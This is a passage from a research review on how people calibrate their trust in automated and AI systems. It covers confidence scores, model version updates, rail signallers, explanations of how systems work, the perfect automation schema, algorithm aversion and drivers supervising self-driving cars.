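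The average bids also do not show whether participants bid less for the kinds of diagram on which they had seen the tool fail, as the decision rule would recommend. Anthis and colleagues suspect that the two patterns of failure were about equally easy to notice, and propose varying how noticeable the patterns are in future experiments. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), researchers have seldom compared patterns of AI error.

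### Confidence scores

Designers can reduce people's need to learn where a system errs by having it attach a probability to each recommendation. For this to work, the probabilities have to be accurate, and people have to act on them. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days for which the system gives an 80% chance of rain.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used rain forecasts and loan applications to test whether people follow a model's predictions more closely when its probabilities are more accurate. In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Some saw a neural network's raw probabilities, which were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Others saw corrected probabilities, which were off by less than 1 point. The correction alone did not make people's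 decisions follow the forecasts more closely.

Nizri and colleagues attribute this to how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In the version the researchers used, a reported 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% like about 17%. The researchers therefore exaggerated the corrected probabilities to cancel out the distortion. People's decisions then followed the forecasts significantly more closely than with any other method, but people did not report more trust in the system.

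A closer match between forecasts and cancellations does not necessarily mean better decisions, because whether to cancel a picnic at a 40% chance of rain depends on how much one minds getting wet. The method also requires showing people a number that the designer knows is wrong. An operator who takes probabilities literally, or who learns from experience what the scores mean, would rely on the system too much.

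### When an update moves the boundary

What an operator has learned about a system's errors can become out of date when the developer changes the software. Suppose that after an update, the screener's aid is right on 95% of bags with electronics and on all of 60 ordinary bags, but its accuracy on the other 20 ordinary bags falls from 95% to 60%. Overall, the aid is now right on 91 bags in 100 instead of 86. However, a screener who still follows it only on ordinary bags will drop from 91 correct decisions to 87. A screener who learns which kinds of bags the updated aid often gets wrong could reach 94.

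In a companion paper, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues report that a more accurate update can make the person and the system perform worse together if it is not compatible with what the person has learned. They defined an update's *backward compatibility* as the percentage of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. They recommend training new versions with a penalty for errors on cases the old version got right.

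Recent language models often lose correct answers in this way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each loss a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new version is wrong when the old one was right, or 100% minus the backward compatibility. For example, an older version of the Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

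Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small, openly available models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296 problems, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of these. The lost answers were not just those the old version had been least confident about. Sheng and Lu tested possible warning signs, such as the new version's low confidence in its answer or a large change in the probabilities it assigned, but none worked best for every task and update. An operator therefore can't expect a simple rule for which problems an updated model may no longer solve.

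Commercial models show the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human grades of how relevant a passage is to a search query with grades from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The instructions were the same for each version. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

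Some updates made the overall results worse. With one set of instructions, exact agreement with human graders on the 2019 test data fell from 56% for GPT-4o Mini to 36% for GPT-5 Mini, but with another set it rose from 39% to 45%. People who have found instructions that work well with one version therefore need to test them again after an update. These studies show how error boundaries move, but neither involved operators, so they don't show whether people notice the change.

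In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. Their 280 participants watched a simple software agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. They corrected its moves, and the program offered an updated agent in response. After a warning that updates could make the agent worse, most participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The experimenters judged each choice by comparing how well the two versions performed across 18 grid layouts.

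When the update was harmful, participants who saw both versions on the layout they had just corrected made the right choice 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw them on a layout where the two versions' scores differed most. Watching the agent on the familiar layout helped people judge whether it had improved there, but was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so a developer relying on user satisfaction would have missed the difference.

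In the more effective method, the program had to score both versions by the correct standard to find the most revealing layout. A developer who has such scores could simply tell users which version does better and where instead. Still, the experiment shows that people may accept a harmful update even after a warning, especially if they see the update succeed on a task they know.

### A field study of rail signallers

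Most of these experiments gave people a short time with an unfamiliar system. In a study published in 2018, Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson instead looked at experienced UK railway signallers supervising Automated Route Setting (ARS), which uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train should go first when some are late. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. They can turn it off, but more often they overrule it on one section of track or set a route before it does.

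A researcher observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. She watched three of them twice, which made 24 sessions of 90 minutes each. Every five seconds, she recorded whether the signaller was monitoring the trains, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works", on a five-point scale.

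On average, signallers spent 48% of their time purely monitoring and 9% intervening. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% and varied widely even between people at the same workstation at the same time of day. The researchers compared the signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation. After excluding repeat observations and two disrupted sessions, they had five people in the high-intervention group and eight in the low-intervention group.

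Signallers who intervened less were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated its feedback, predictability and reliability higher, had more faith in it in unexpected situations, and trusted it more overall. The groups did not differ on any of the three statements about its competence. Laboratory studies, many of them using a simulated pasteurisation plant, had found that reliability and competence influenced trust most. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical systems.

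This conclusion is plausible, but the contrast with the laboratory may be smaller than it seems. Experimenters often vary a system's reliability on purpose, whereas a railway needs a system that is always reliable. All the signallers agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, so their views on this cannot explain why some intervened more than others. Competence may still be essential to their trust. They also rated ARS poorly in disrupted conditions, so they had at least a rough idea of its error boundary.

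With 19 statements and three types of activity (monitoring, intervening and time not spent on signalling), there were 57 possible comparisons, about three of which would look significant by chance. The researchers found nine significant differences on individual statements, more than chance would suggest, but with so few people, the ranking of understanding above the other influences is uncertain. One signaller also intervened much more in one session than in another at the same workstation, although both ran smoothly, so a single session may not show a person's usual behaviour.

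This correlational study cannot show that understanding ARS leads signallers to intervene less. Signallers who leave ARS alone may come to understand it better because they see more of what it does, or experience may both improve understanding and reduce intervention. The questionnaire measured how well signallers felt they understood ARS. The researchers did not test whether signallers could predict its decisions, or assess whether each intervention was correct. A signaller with an excellent mental model might intervene often if ARS often made poor choices on that stretch of track.

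## What explaining a system does to trust and error detection

Safety engineers often assume that people who understand a system better will oversee it better. The rail signallers who felt they understood Automated Route Setting intervened less, which seems to fit this assumption, but that study could not show what their understanding changed. Experimenters can test the assumption by telling people different things about the same system and comparing how they use it.

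Explanations can tell people how a system works, how well it performs overall, or where it fails. An airport, for example, could tell a screener that the decision aid learned from labelled images of earlier bags, that it is right on 86 bags in 100, or that it is right only half the time on bags full of electronics. Knowing about the electronics lets the screener decide bag by bag whether to follow the aid, while knowing only the overall figure gives the screener reason to make the same choice for every bag. Knowing about the training images helps only if the screener can work out from them which bags the aid is likely to get wrong.

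### Why an aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

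One likely reason is that people take an unexplained error as a sign that an aid is generally poor, but an explained error as a sign of a specific weakness. Similarly, in Beggiato's study, cruise control failures did not reduce trust among drivers who already knew about the system's limits.

Whether explaining an aid's errors helps depends on how good the aid is. If a few errors have put people off a good aid, the explanation brings their trust closer to what the aid can do. If the aid is poor, the explanation leads them to rely on it when they should not. It also matters whether operators can tell when the explanation applies. A screener who learns that the aid mistakes hair dryers for guns because their outlines are similar can look for a hair dryer in the image. If the aid errs because of a pattern the screener cannot see, the explanation makes the errors seem excusable but does not help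 anyone find them.

### Teaching people how a music recommender works

The best-known evidence for teaching people how a system works comes from *Tell Me More?* by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012). They built AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. Users could steer it by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or telling it to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music.

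Sixty-two people, only one of whom had a background in computer science, used AuPair for five days. Half received a 15-minute tutorial on its functions. The other half received the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, such as how it measured the similarity of two artists from the words people used to describe them.

The researchers measured participants' mental models with six questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more music by artists similar to the Beatles. Each answer counted as +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 (always certain and wrong) to +24 (always certain and right). The group that had learned how AuPair worked scored significantly higher on both the first and fifth days. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so the group without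 the lesson did not catch up by using the system for a few days.

Participants whose mental models improved most over the five days were also more likely to get AuPair to play what they wanted. This is a correlation, and people who took more interest in AuPair may have both learned more about it and worked harder at adjusting it.

Two features of the study probably favoured the longer tutorial. First, Kulesza and colleagues chose its content by going through everything a user could do in AuPair and describing how the recommender would respond, so it taught people what to do as well as how the system worked. This is the kind of knowledge Kieras and Bovair found useful. Second, the listener decides what counts as a good song, so nobody had to notice that a plausible recommendation was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such teaching can help people control a system, but not that it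 helps them catch its errors.

### An assistant with planted errors

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people in Montréal who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave them errors to catch. Each participant had 15 minutes, or 20 if needed, to write a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer service job.

Participants wrote in a modified version of CoAuthor, a program that suggests up to five ways to continue the text when the writer presses Tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Participants could also type instructions, such as "use positive language", into a separate box. Before showing the five suggestions, the program picked two at random and had the model rewrite each with one spelling or grammatical mistake.

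Half the participants first watched a video of about four minutes on how to use CoAuthor. The others watched a video of about nine minutes that covered the same material and also explained how the program works. A language model generates a list of suggestions, which the program filters, and the video gave examples of how the existing text and the instructions affect those suggestions. The researchers expected the second group to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters.

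| | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven questions about CoAuthor | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with an error | 15% | 23% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | about 2 | about 3 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The longer video improved understanding. For example, 79% of those who watched it knew that the program filters the model's suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. But the grammar checker Grammarly found more errors in the longer-video group's final letters, a difference usually considered moderate (*d* = 0.67). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, how much of the letter they wrote themselves, or how the researchers rated the letters' relevance, clarity and tone.

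Two of every five suggestions were faulty, so if people had ignored errors, about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have been faulty. Both groups did much better than this, and most people said in interviews that they had noticed mistakes. The group with the longer video therefore did check the suggestions, but seems to have checked them less thoroughly than the other group.

Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one explanation. Learning how the assistant works may have made it seem more competent, so people relied on it more. The higher ratings for ease of use fit this explanation, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. The survey had no direct question about how much people trusted the assistant. The researchers also suggest that people who had learned how the assistant generates text may have paid more attention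 to the content of its suggestions than to their grammar.

There are also reasons to doubt that the longer video caused the extra errors at all:

- Five more minutes of instruction may have tired people or made them less attentive. Five of the 24 people who watched the longer video wrongly answered or did not know whether CoAuthor relies on AI, while everyone in the other group answered correctly. The researchers suspect that they misread the question.
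- Only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The difference in the share of accepted suggestions with errors had fallen short of significance even before that (*p* = 0.08).
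- In a pilot study of eight people, the result went the other way. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how the assistant works and 22% of those accepted by the others.

The imbalance in native language matters most for the main result. Grammarly counted every mistake in the letter, including those in the roughly 60% of the text that participants wrote themselves. The researchers did not report a version of this comparison that accounted for native language. The pilot was too small to provide much evidence of a benefit, but it shows how easily small groups can differ by this much in either direction.

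The experiment thus provides only weak evidence that teaching people how an assistant works makes them worse at catching its errors, and no evidence that it makes them better. There was little reason to expect an improvement. The researchers inserted the mistakes at random in an extra step, so knowing how a language model continues a sentence could not help anyone predict which suggestions would be faulty. People had to read each suggestion carefully, which both groups already knew how to do.

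### Overall accuracy and accuracy case by case

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared information about how well a system performs with information about where it fails. In the study, 272 US adults used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 cases for a bonus and learned after each one whether they were right.

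One group worked alone. The other four saw the predictions of an AI model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The first of these four saw only the predictions. The second was also told that the model was 80% accurate, the third also saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth also saw how accurate the model was for similar people. The researchers calculated that last figure by training a simpler model to group cases by whether the first model tended to get them right.

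The group working alone made 78.0% of decisions correctly. People who saw only the prediction scored 79.0%, slightly worse than if they had followed it every time. Those who also saw the model's overall accuracy scored 79.6%, which was not significantly better than working alone. The groups with information about each case did significantly better, at 82.5% with the model's confidence and 81.5% with its accuracy for similar people. They made one or two more correct decisions out of 40 than the group working alone.

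The reason becomes clearer from when people followed the model. On half of its eight errors, the confidence or accuracy figure was low, which gave people a useful warning. On the other half it was misleadingly high. The next table shows how each type of information changed the odds of following the model, compared with seeing only its prediction. (The odds are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, so someone who follows advice three times in four has odds of 3.)

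| Information added | Model right | Model wrong, low figure | Model wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | +32% | +38% | +31% |
| Confidence in each prediction | +106% | −39% | +179% |
| Accuracy for similar people | +123% | −45% | +88% |

Learning the model's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed it by about a third whether it was right or wrong, although the increases on its errors were not statistically significant. One would expect this, because the figure is the same for every case and so does not help people choose when to follow the model.

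The case-by-case figures helped people choose, but people also believed the figures when they were misleading. Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing the model's accuracy for similar people produced slightly better calibration than showing its confidence. However, the differences between the two groups were not significant, and the group that saw the model's confidence made slightly more correct decisions. The misleading figures largely cancelled the benefit of the useful warnings, so most of the improvement came from people following the model more often when it was right.

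A warning that an aid may be wrong can be useful even when most of the warnings are false alarms. Suppose an airport's aid is right on 80 bags in 100, while a screener working alone has a 70% chance of being right on any bag. A warning light comes on for 20 of the bags. If the aid is wrong on seven of those 20, then 13 of the warnings are false alarms, but the screener can expect to get 14 bags right by ignoring the aid, one more than the aid does. If the light comes on at random, the aid will be wrong on only about four of the 20, and the screener can expect to lose about two correct decisions by ignoring it. The screener may also find the same bags difficult as the aid does, in which case the warning would have to be more accurate to be worth following.

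Information about each case changed what participants did, but their own reports would not have revealed this. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the model or how well they thought they understood it.

### Showing the public what a medical system cannot do

Warnings about a system's limits can also raise trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), showed 418 UK adults an AI system for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 images, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

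Everyone first received a general introduction to the system. One group saw no example predictions. Three other groups each saw either confident examples, unconfident examples, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the mark on the skin was the same.

The group that learned of this weakness rated its trust in the individual predictions about 6 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the group that saw no examples, and estimated the predictions' accuracy as about 6 points higher. Overall trust in the system, measured with a longer questionnaire at the end, did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between participants, such as general readiness to trust.

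The extra trust may have come from the warning about the system's weakness, from the examples, or simply from receiving more information. The group that received the warning had also seen two examples, and its trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that had seen the same kinds of examples without the warning.

Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the system's actual performance. For trust in individual predictions, the set of 15 images a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, while the introduction explained about 3%. The researchers conclude that experience of particular cases matters more than what people learn in advance.

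The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The system performed better on some sets of images than on others, so even a person who gave every prediction the same rating would be closer to the truth on some sets. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves, the introduction explained nearly as much of the variation (5.4%) as the set of images did (6.4%).

People's calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but nobody told them whether the predictions were correct, so they could not find out whether the reliability score they saw was useful. Behzad's participants, by contrast, learned the right answer every time.

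### Telling drivers about limits

Drivers can notice a system's failures themselves because they see and feel what the car does. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (2018), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues had 56 people use a more capable and a less capable automated driving system in a simulator. Telling drivers what a system could and could not do increased their trust in it, and average trust in the two systems ended up similar.

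A driver who knows where the weaker system stops working may reasonably trust it everywhere else, so this result may not reflect poor calibration, even though one system deserved more trust than the other. A single trust rating cannot distinguish this driver from one who trusts both systems everywhere. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare how drivers behave inside and outside each system's limits, as Beggiato did with the visual task.

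A designer could instead tell drivers about a limit when it matters. Manser, Campbell and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*. Each driver used a Level 3 system and a Level 4 system twice each. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but may need the driver to take over, while a Level 4 system can bring the car to safety without help.

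For half the drivers, the display showed only whether the system was on. For the others, an icon also turned yellow and flashed, with two beeps, when the system had trouble interpreting the road, for instance when lane markings were faded or a motorcycle pulled in ahead. The extra signal made no significant difference to the drivers' trust or to how accurately they answered questions about the system.

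The car's behavior had more influence. In difficult situations, the Level 3 system drifted in its lane or followed too closely, while the Level 4 system drove normally. After the second drive with each, average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.28 for Level 3 and 3.65 for Level 4. Drivers correctly answered 58% of questions about the Level 3 system and 74% of those about the Level 4 system.

The signal may have failed because it indicated only that the system was having difficulty, not what the difficulty was or what might happen next. In the Level 4 drives, it also came on when the car was handling the situation well, so drivers had some reason to ignore it. Moreover, the questionnaires measured general understanding and trust, and a warning can help a driver look up at the right moment without changing either. Behzad's participants similarly used case-by-case information without reporting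 more trust. With only 24 drivers per group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

Instruction before the drives seemed more effective. After a training video, the average score on the questions rose from 43.5% to 60.7%. Much of this gain came from questions about operating the system, such as how to turn it on. The score on those questions rose from about 30% to 65%. All the drivers watched the video, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

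### When people correct a system's errors

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested whether people's trust in a system is affected by believing that it learns from their corrections. In their first experiment, participants reviewed a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only indicated whether the system was right, while others corrected its errors by adjusting the boxes. The researchers led some participants to believe that the system was improving in response, though it never changed.

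This belief had no significant effect on trust or on how accurate people thought the system was. But people who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate, and trusted it less, than people who only marked it right or wrong. Perhaps working through an error in detail makes it more memorable.

In two further experiments, participants instead chose the words that best showed a text's topic, and correcting the system's choices did not lower their trust. These participants thought their system was getting better over time, whereas those who worked with photographs thought theirs was getting worse, although neither system's accuracy changed. Whether an object is inside a box has a right answer, but people can disagree about which words matter most, so adjusting the words may feel more like teaching the system one's preferences than repairing its mistakes. The same may be true of choosing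 music, which is another reason not to assume that Kulesza's results apply to work with right and wrong answers.

### Which information helps, and whom

Information about where a system fails seems most likely to improve calibration, provided people can connect it to the case in front of them. Behzad's participants could do this because each prediction came with its own figure, and Beggiato's drivers could because they recognised the situations described to them. A general warning, such as the one about rotated and blurred skin images, is less useful to someone who cannot tell whether it applies to the image on the screen.

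Telling operators how accurate a system is overall, or why it sometimes errs, mostly raises or lowers their trust. This still helps people whose trust is wrong in a known direction, such as those who have stopped using a good aid after seeing a few errors. The same information may harm people who already rely on a system too much. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its operators trust the system too much or too little before deciding what to tell them.

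Teaching people how a system works reliably improves their understanding of it, and seems worthwhile where they can use that understanding to adjust the system. The evidence that it helps them catch errors is much weaker. However, nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, ordinary drivers or members of the public, who had at most a few hours with a system. Nobody taught them for weeks or tested them on rare failures. A maintenance engineer or an experienced signaller might get more from the same explanation because they can combine it with long practice in the task.

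## Expectations before use and after the first failure

Most people have expectations of a system before they see it work. They may have read its name in an advertisement, heard a colleague complain about it or used a similar machine. People with no such information commonly assume that a machine is perfect, according to *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*. Many users of ChatGPT, for example, trusted its answers straight away, although some of the answers cited sources that did not exist.

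Expectations set a person's initial trust and affect how the person interprets what happens next. Suppose an airport screener's decision aid clears a bag that the screener thinks contains a knife. A screener who believes the aid never misses anything may decide that the shape was only a pen. One who thinks the aid is poor will count this as another mistake. If nobody opens the bag, both may become more confident in what they already believed.

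In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. Students judged the same aid differently depending on their own characteristics, and these judgments explained a further 52% of the variation in trust after accounting for the aid's actual characteristics.

Kraus et al. (2019), who studied highly automated driving, describe early trust as vague and unstable. It changes quickly with new information at first and stabilizes as the person gets to know the system, so an early failure can have a large effect on trust.

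### The perfect automation schema

In psychology, a schema is a set of existing beliefs that a person uses to interpret new events. The *perfect automation schema* is a tendency to see automation as infallible. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002. They had observed that people with a stronger schema lost more trust when automation made errors, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*.

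*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee, Merritt and colleagues, 2015) introduces a questionnaire to measure the schema and proposes that the schema has two parts. *High expectations* is the belief that automated systems perform very well. *All-or-none thinking* is the belief that a system either works perfectly or does not work at all.

In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, used imperfect aids and reported their trust. The questionnaire's two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, were only weakly related. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after an aid made errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss.

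This may seem odd, since a failure ought to disappoint the people who expected most. A numerical example shows how it can happen. Suppose two screeners expect a new aid to be right on 97% of bags. The first thinks of accuracy as a matter of degree, and her belief is about as firm as if she had seen the aid get 97 bags right out of 100. After one error, she expects it to be right on 97 bags out of 101, or 96%.

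The second screener believes there is a 95% chance that the aid works and is right 99.9% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. An error is 500 times more likely from a broken aid than from a working one (50% against 0.1%). After one error, he should therefore put the chance that the aid works at only about 4% and expect it to be right 52% of the time. Both screeners reasoned correctly from their beliefs, but the second screener's beliefs did not allow for a good aid that sometimes errs.

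Other studies have produced less consistent results. In three of them, including one with F-16 pilots whose aircraft could automatically avoid hitting the ground, high expectations were associated with greater trust, but all-or-none thinking was not. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, however, all-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of low trust. Its 118 participants worked with a simulated robot that judged whether city scenes were dangerous.

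These results may be compatible. High expectations could raise people's initial trust, while all-or-none thinking could lower it once they see errors. If so, all-or-none thinking would have little visible effect among users of a system that seldom fails. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure.

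Merritt and Ilgen also found that students who were more disposed to trust machines lost more trust when the aid performed badly. This need not be an overreaction, since people who start with more trust have more to lose. If one student's trust drops from 90 to 50 and another's from 60 to 50, the first has lost four times as much, but both now trust the aid equally. In a later baggage-screening experiment with 225 participants, those who expected automation to be trustworthy were also more sensitive to changes in an aid's reliability. This fits Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

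### A first failure, step by step

*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) tracked people's trust in a forecasting system before and after a single error. In the first study, 286 people estimated the first-year college grades of 12 real students, one per round, with the help of the system's forecast. After each round, they saw the actual grade and rated their confidence in the system from 0% to 100%. The forecasts were close to perfect in every round except the sixth, when the forecast was off by more than 20%.

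One error of this kind is enough to lower trust in later interactions. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* cites evidence that, when expectations were high, trust falls more steeply after a machine's error than after a person's, because people do not expect a human partner to be perfect.

How far trust falls after an error depends partly on the error's consequences. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants tried to recognise images they had seen before. On each of 40 trials they chose an image, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again and rated their trust. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. Trust fell further after a failure when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a success when the participant's first answer had been wrong. People would presumably give a medical program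 more credit for finding a cancer that the doctor missed than for finding one that the doctor also found, even though the program was right both times.

The fall in trust also depends on how easy the failed task looks, and Candrian and Scherer cite evidence that failures on easy tasks do more harm. In one target-detection experiment, people whose aid had missed easy targets also disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they needed its help, and so performed worse. They seem to have reasoned that a machine that fails at something simple cannot be good at something hard. That inference is sensible with human colleagues but unsafe with AI systems, whose errors often don't match what people find difficult. However, Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference between failures on simple and complex diagrams.

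People then look for a cause. They expect the error to happen again if they blame something lasting, and are readier to overlook it if they blame something temporary. Candrian and Scherer tested this by showing all participants the same forecasts, but telling half that they came from an "algorithmic" system with fixed rules and half that they came from an "AI" system that learned from data. After the error, average trust was 57 for the "algorithm" and 67 for the "AI", and people thought the algorithm was more likely to make a similar error.

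In the second study, 657 people forecast the prices of either shares or cryptocurrencies, which the researchers described as harder to predict. Trust after the error was again higher for the "AI" (67 against 63), even after the researchers adjusted for trust just before it. It was also higher for cryptocurrencies (67) than for shares (63). The effect of the label did not differ significantly between the two tasks, so the study does not establish Candrian and Scherer's conclusion that the label stops mattering when the task is hard.

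Trust recovers more slowly than it falls. In the study of college grades, trust rose by about 2.4 points per round for the "AI" and 1.6 for the "algorithm" once the forecasts were accurate again. Trust can recover even while a fault continues. In a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated plant with a recurring fault. Their trust reached its lowest point after six trials and then gradually rose. They may have learned to work around the fault, as drivers do with a limitation they know about.

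However, trust can recover only if people keep seeing the aid's answers. The screener whose estimate of the aid's accuracy fell to 52% would return to 99% after seeing ten correct answers in a row, but he won't see them if he has stopped consulting the aid. Participants in a forecasting game have to see every forecast, so trust probably recovers more easily there than in a workplace where people can switch the system off. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, and suggests that people who expected no errors give too much weight to the ones they see.

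### Algorithm aversion since 2015

The best-known work on how people react to a machine's errors comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The tasks included predicting how well business school applicants would do. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts and saw it make errors. They were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

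The experiments gave the field the term "algorithm aversion". Many writers have since used it for a general dislike of advice from machines, but later results do not support such a broad reading. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found that after bad advice, people reduced their use of a computer's advice more than a person's. It did not find that people generally used human advice more.

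*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of aversion. Participants estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. But they had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

Whether people have already seen the machine err explains much of the disagreement. They often prefer its advice until they see a mistake, then turn away from it faster than they would from a person's, as one would expect if they began by thinking the machine nearly perfect. Dietvorst and colleagues also reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

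The 2015 experiments used simple statistical models, and Candrian and Scherer's results suggest that people may be more forgiving of a system they believe can learn. It is therefore uncertain how large the effect is for present AI systems. People may also use these systems many times a day, and a single decision about a bonus after a short demonstration is a poor model of that use.

### Drivers who waited for the car to act

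Operators may keep expecting too much of a system for a long time if it seldom fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how this affects drivers in three experiments on a Swedish test track. The 106 participants were all Volvo employees, but none worked on developing automated driving. Each supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes without other traffic, the vehicle in front swerved around an obstacle about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

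In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told only that the car could drive itself but that they should supervise it. The car braked automatically for the obstacle, a stationary balloon car. Eleven drivers had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, and one was asleep when the car braked. Only six steered to avoid the obstacle, and just one of them did so before the braking began.

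For the other two experiments, the researchers gave drivers fuller instructions and added reminders to look at the road and, in some conditions, to hold the wheel. This time the car did not brake.

| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Look at the road | Garbage bag | 16 | 5 |
| Half-hour training | Look at the road | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
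| Half-hour training | Look at the road | Balloon car | 15 | 3 |
| Half-hour training | Look at the road and hold the wheel | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Half-hour training | Look at the road and hold the wheel | Balloon car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The training had covered objects on the road that the car would not detect, and included a video of such a case. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite both kinds of reminder had their hands on the wheel. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who did not. Several said they had thought the car would brake or steer. One reason they gave for trusting it was that it had driven without error until then.

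Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers who see a threat must also realise that the car will not deal with it. The drivers' explanations support this, but attention also mattered. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, when those who had done nothing may have wanted to justify their inaction.

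The setting may also have encouraged passivity. Some drivers said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous in a controlled test, and a backup safety driver was in the car. The experiments also do not show that instruction is useless, because all the drivers whose car did not brake for the obstacle had received some information about the car's limits from the manual or the training.

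In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back, and five drivers still hit the bag. Evidently, not every driver expected the braking to fail after the lane keeping had failed. Drivers may have treated the two as separate abilities, or their trust may have recovered in the meantime.

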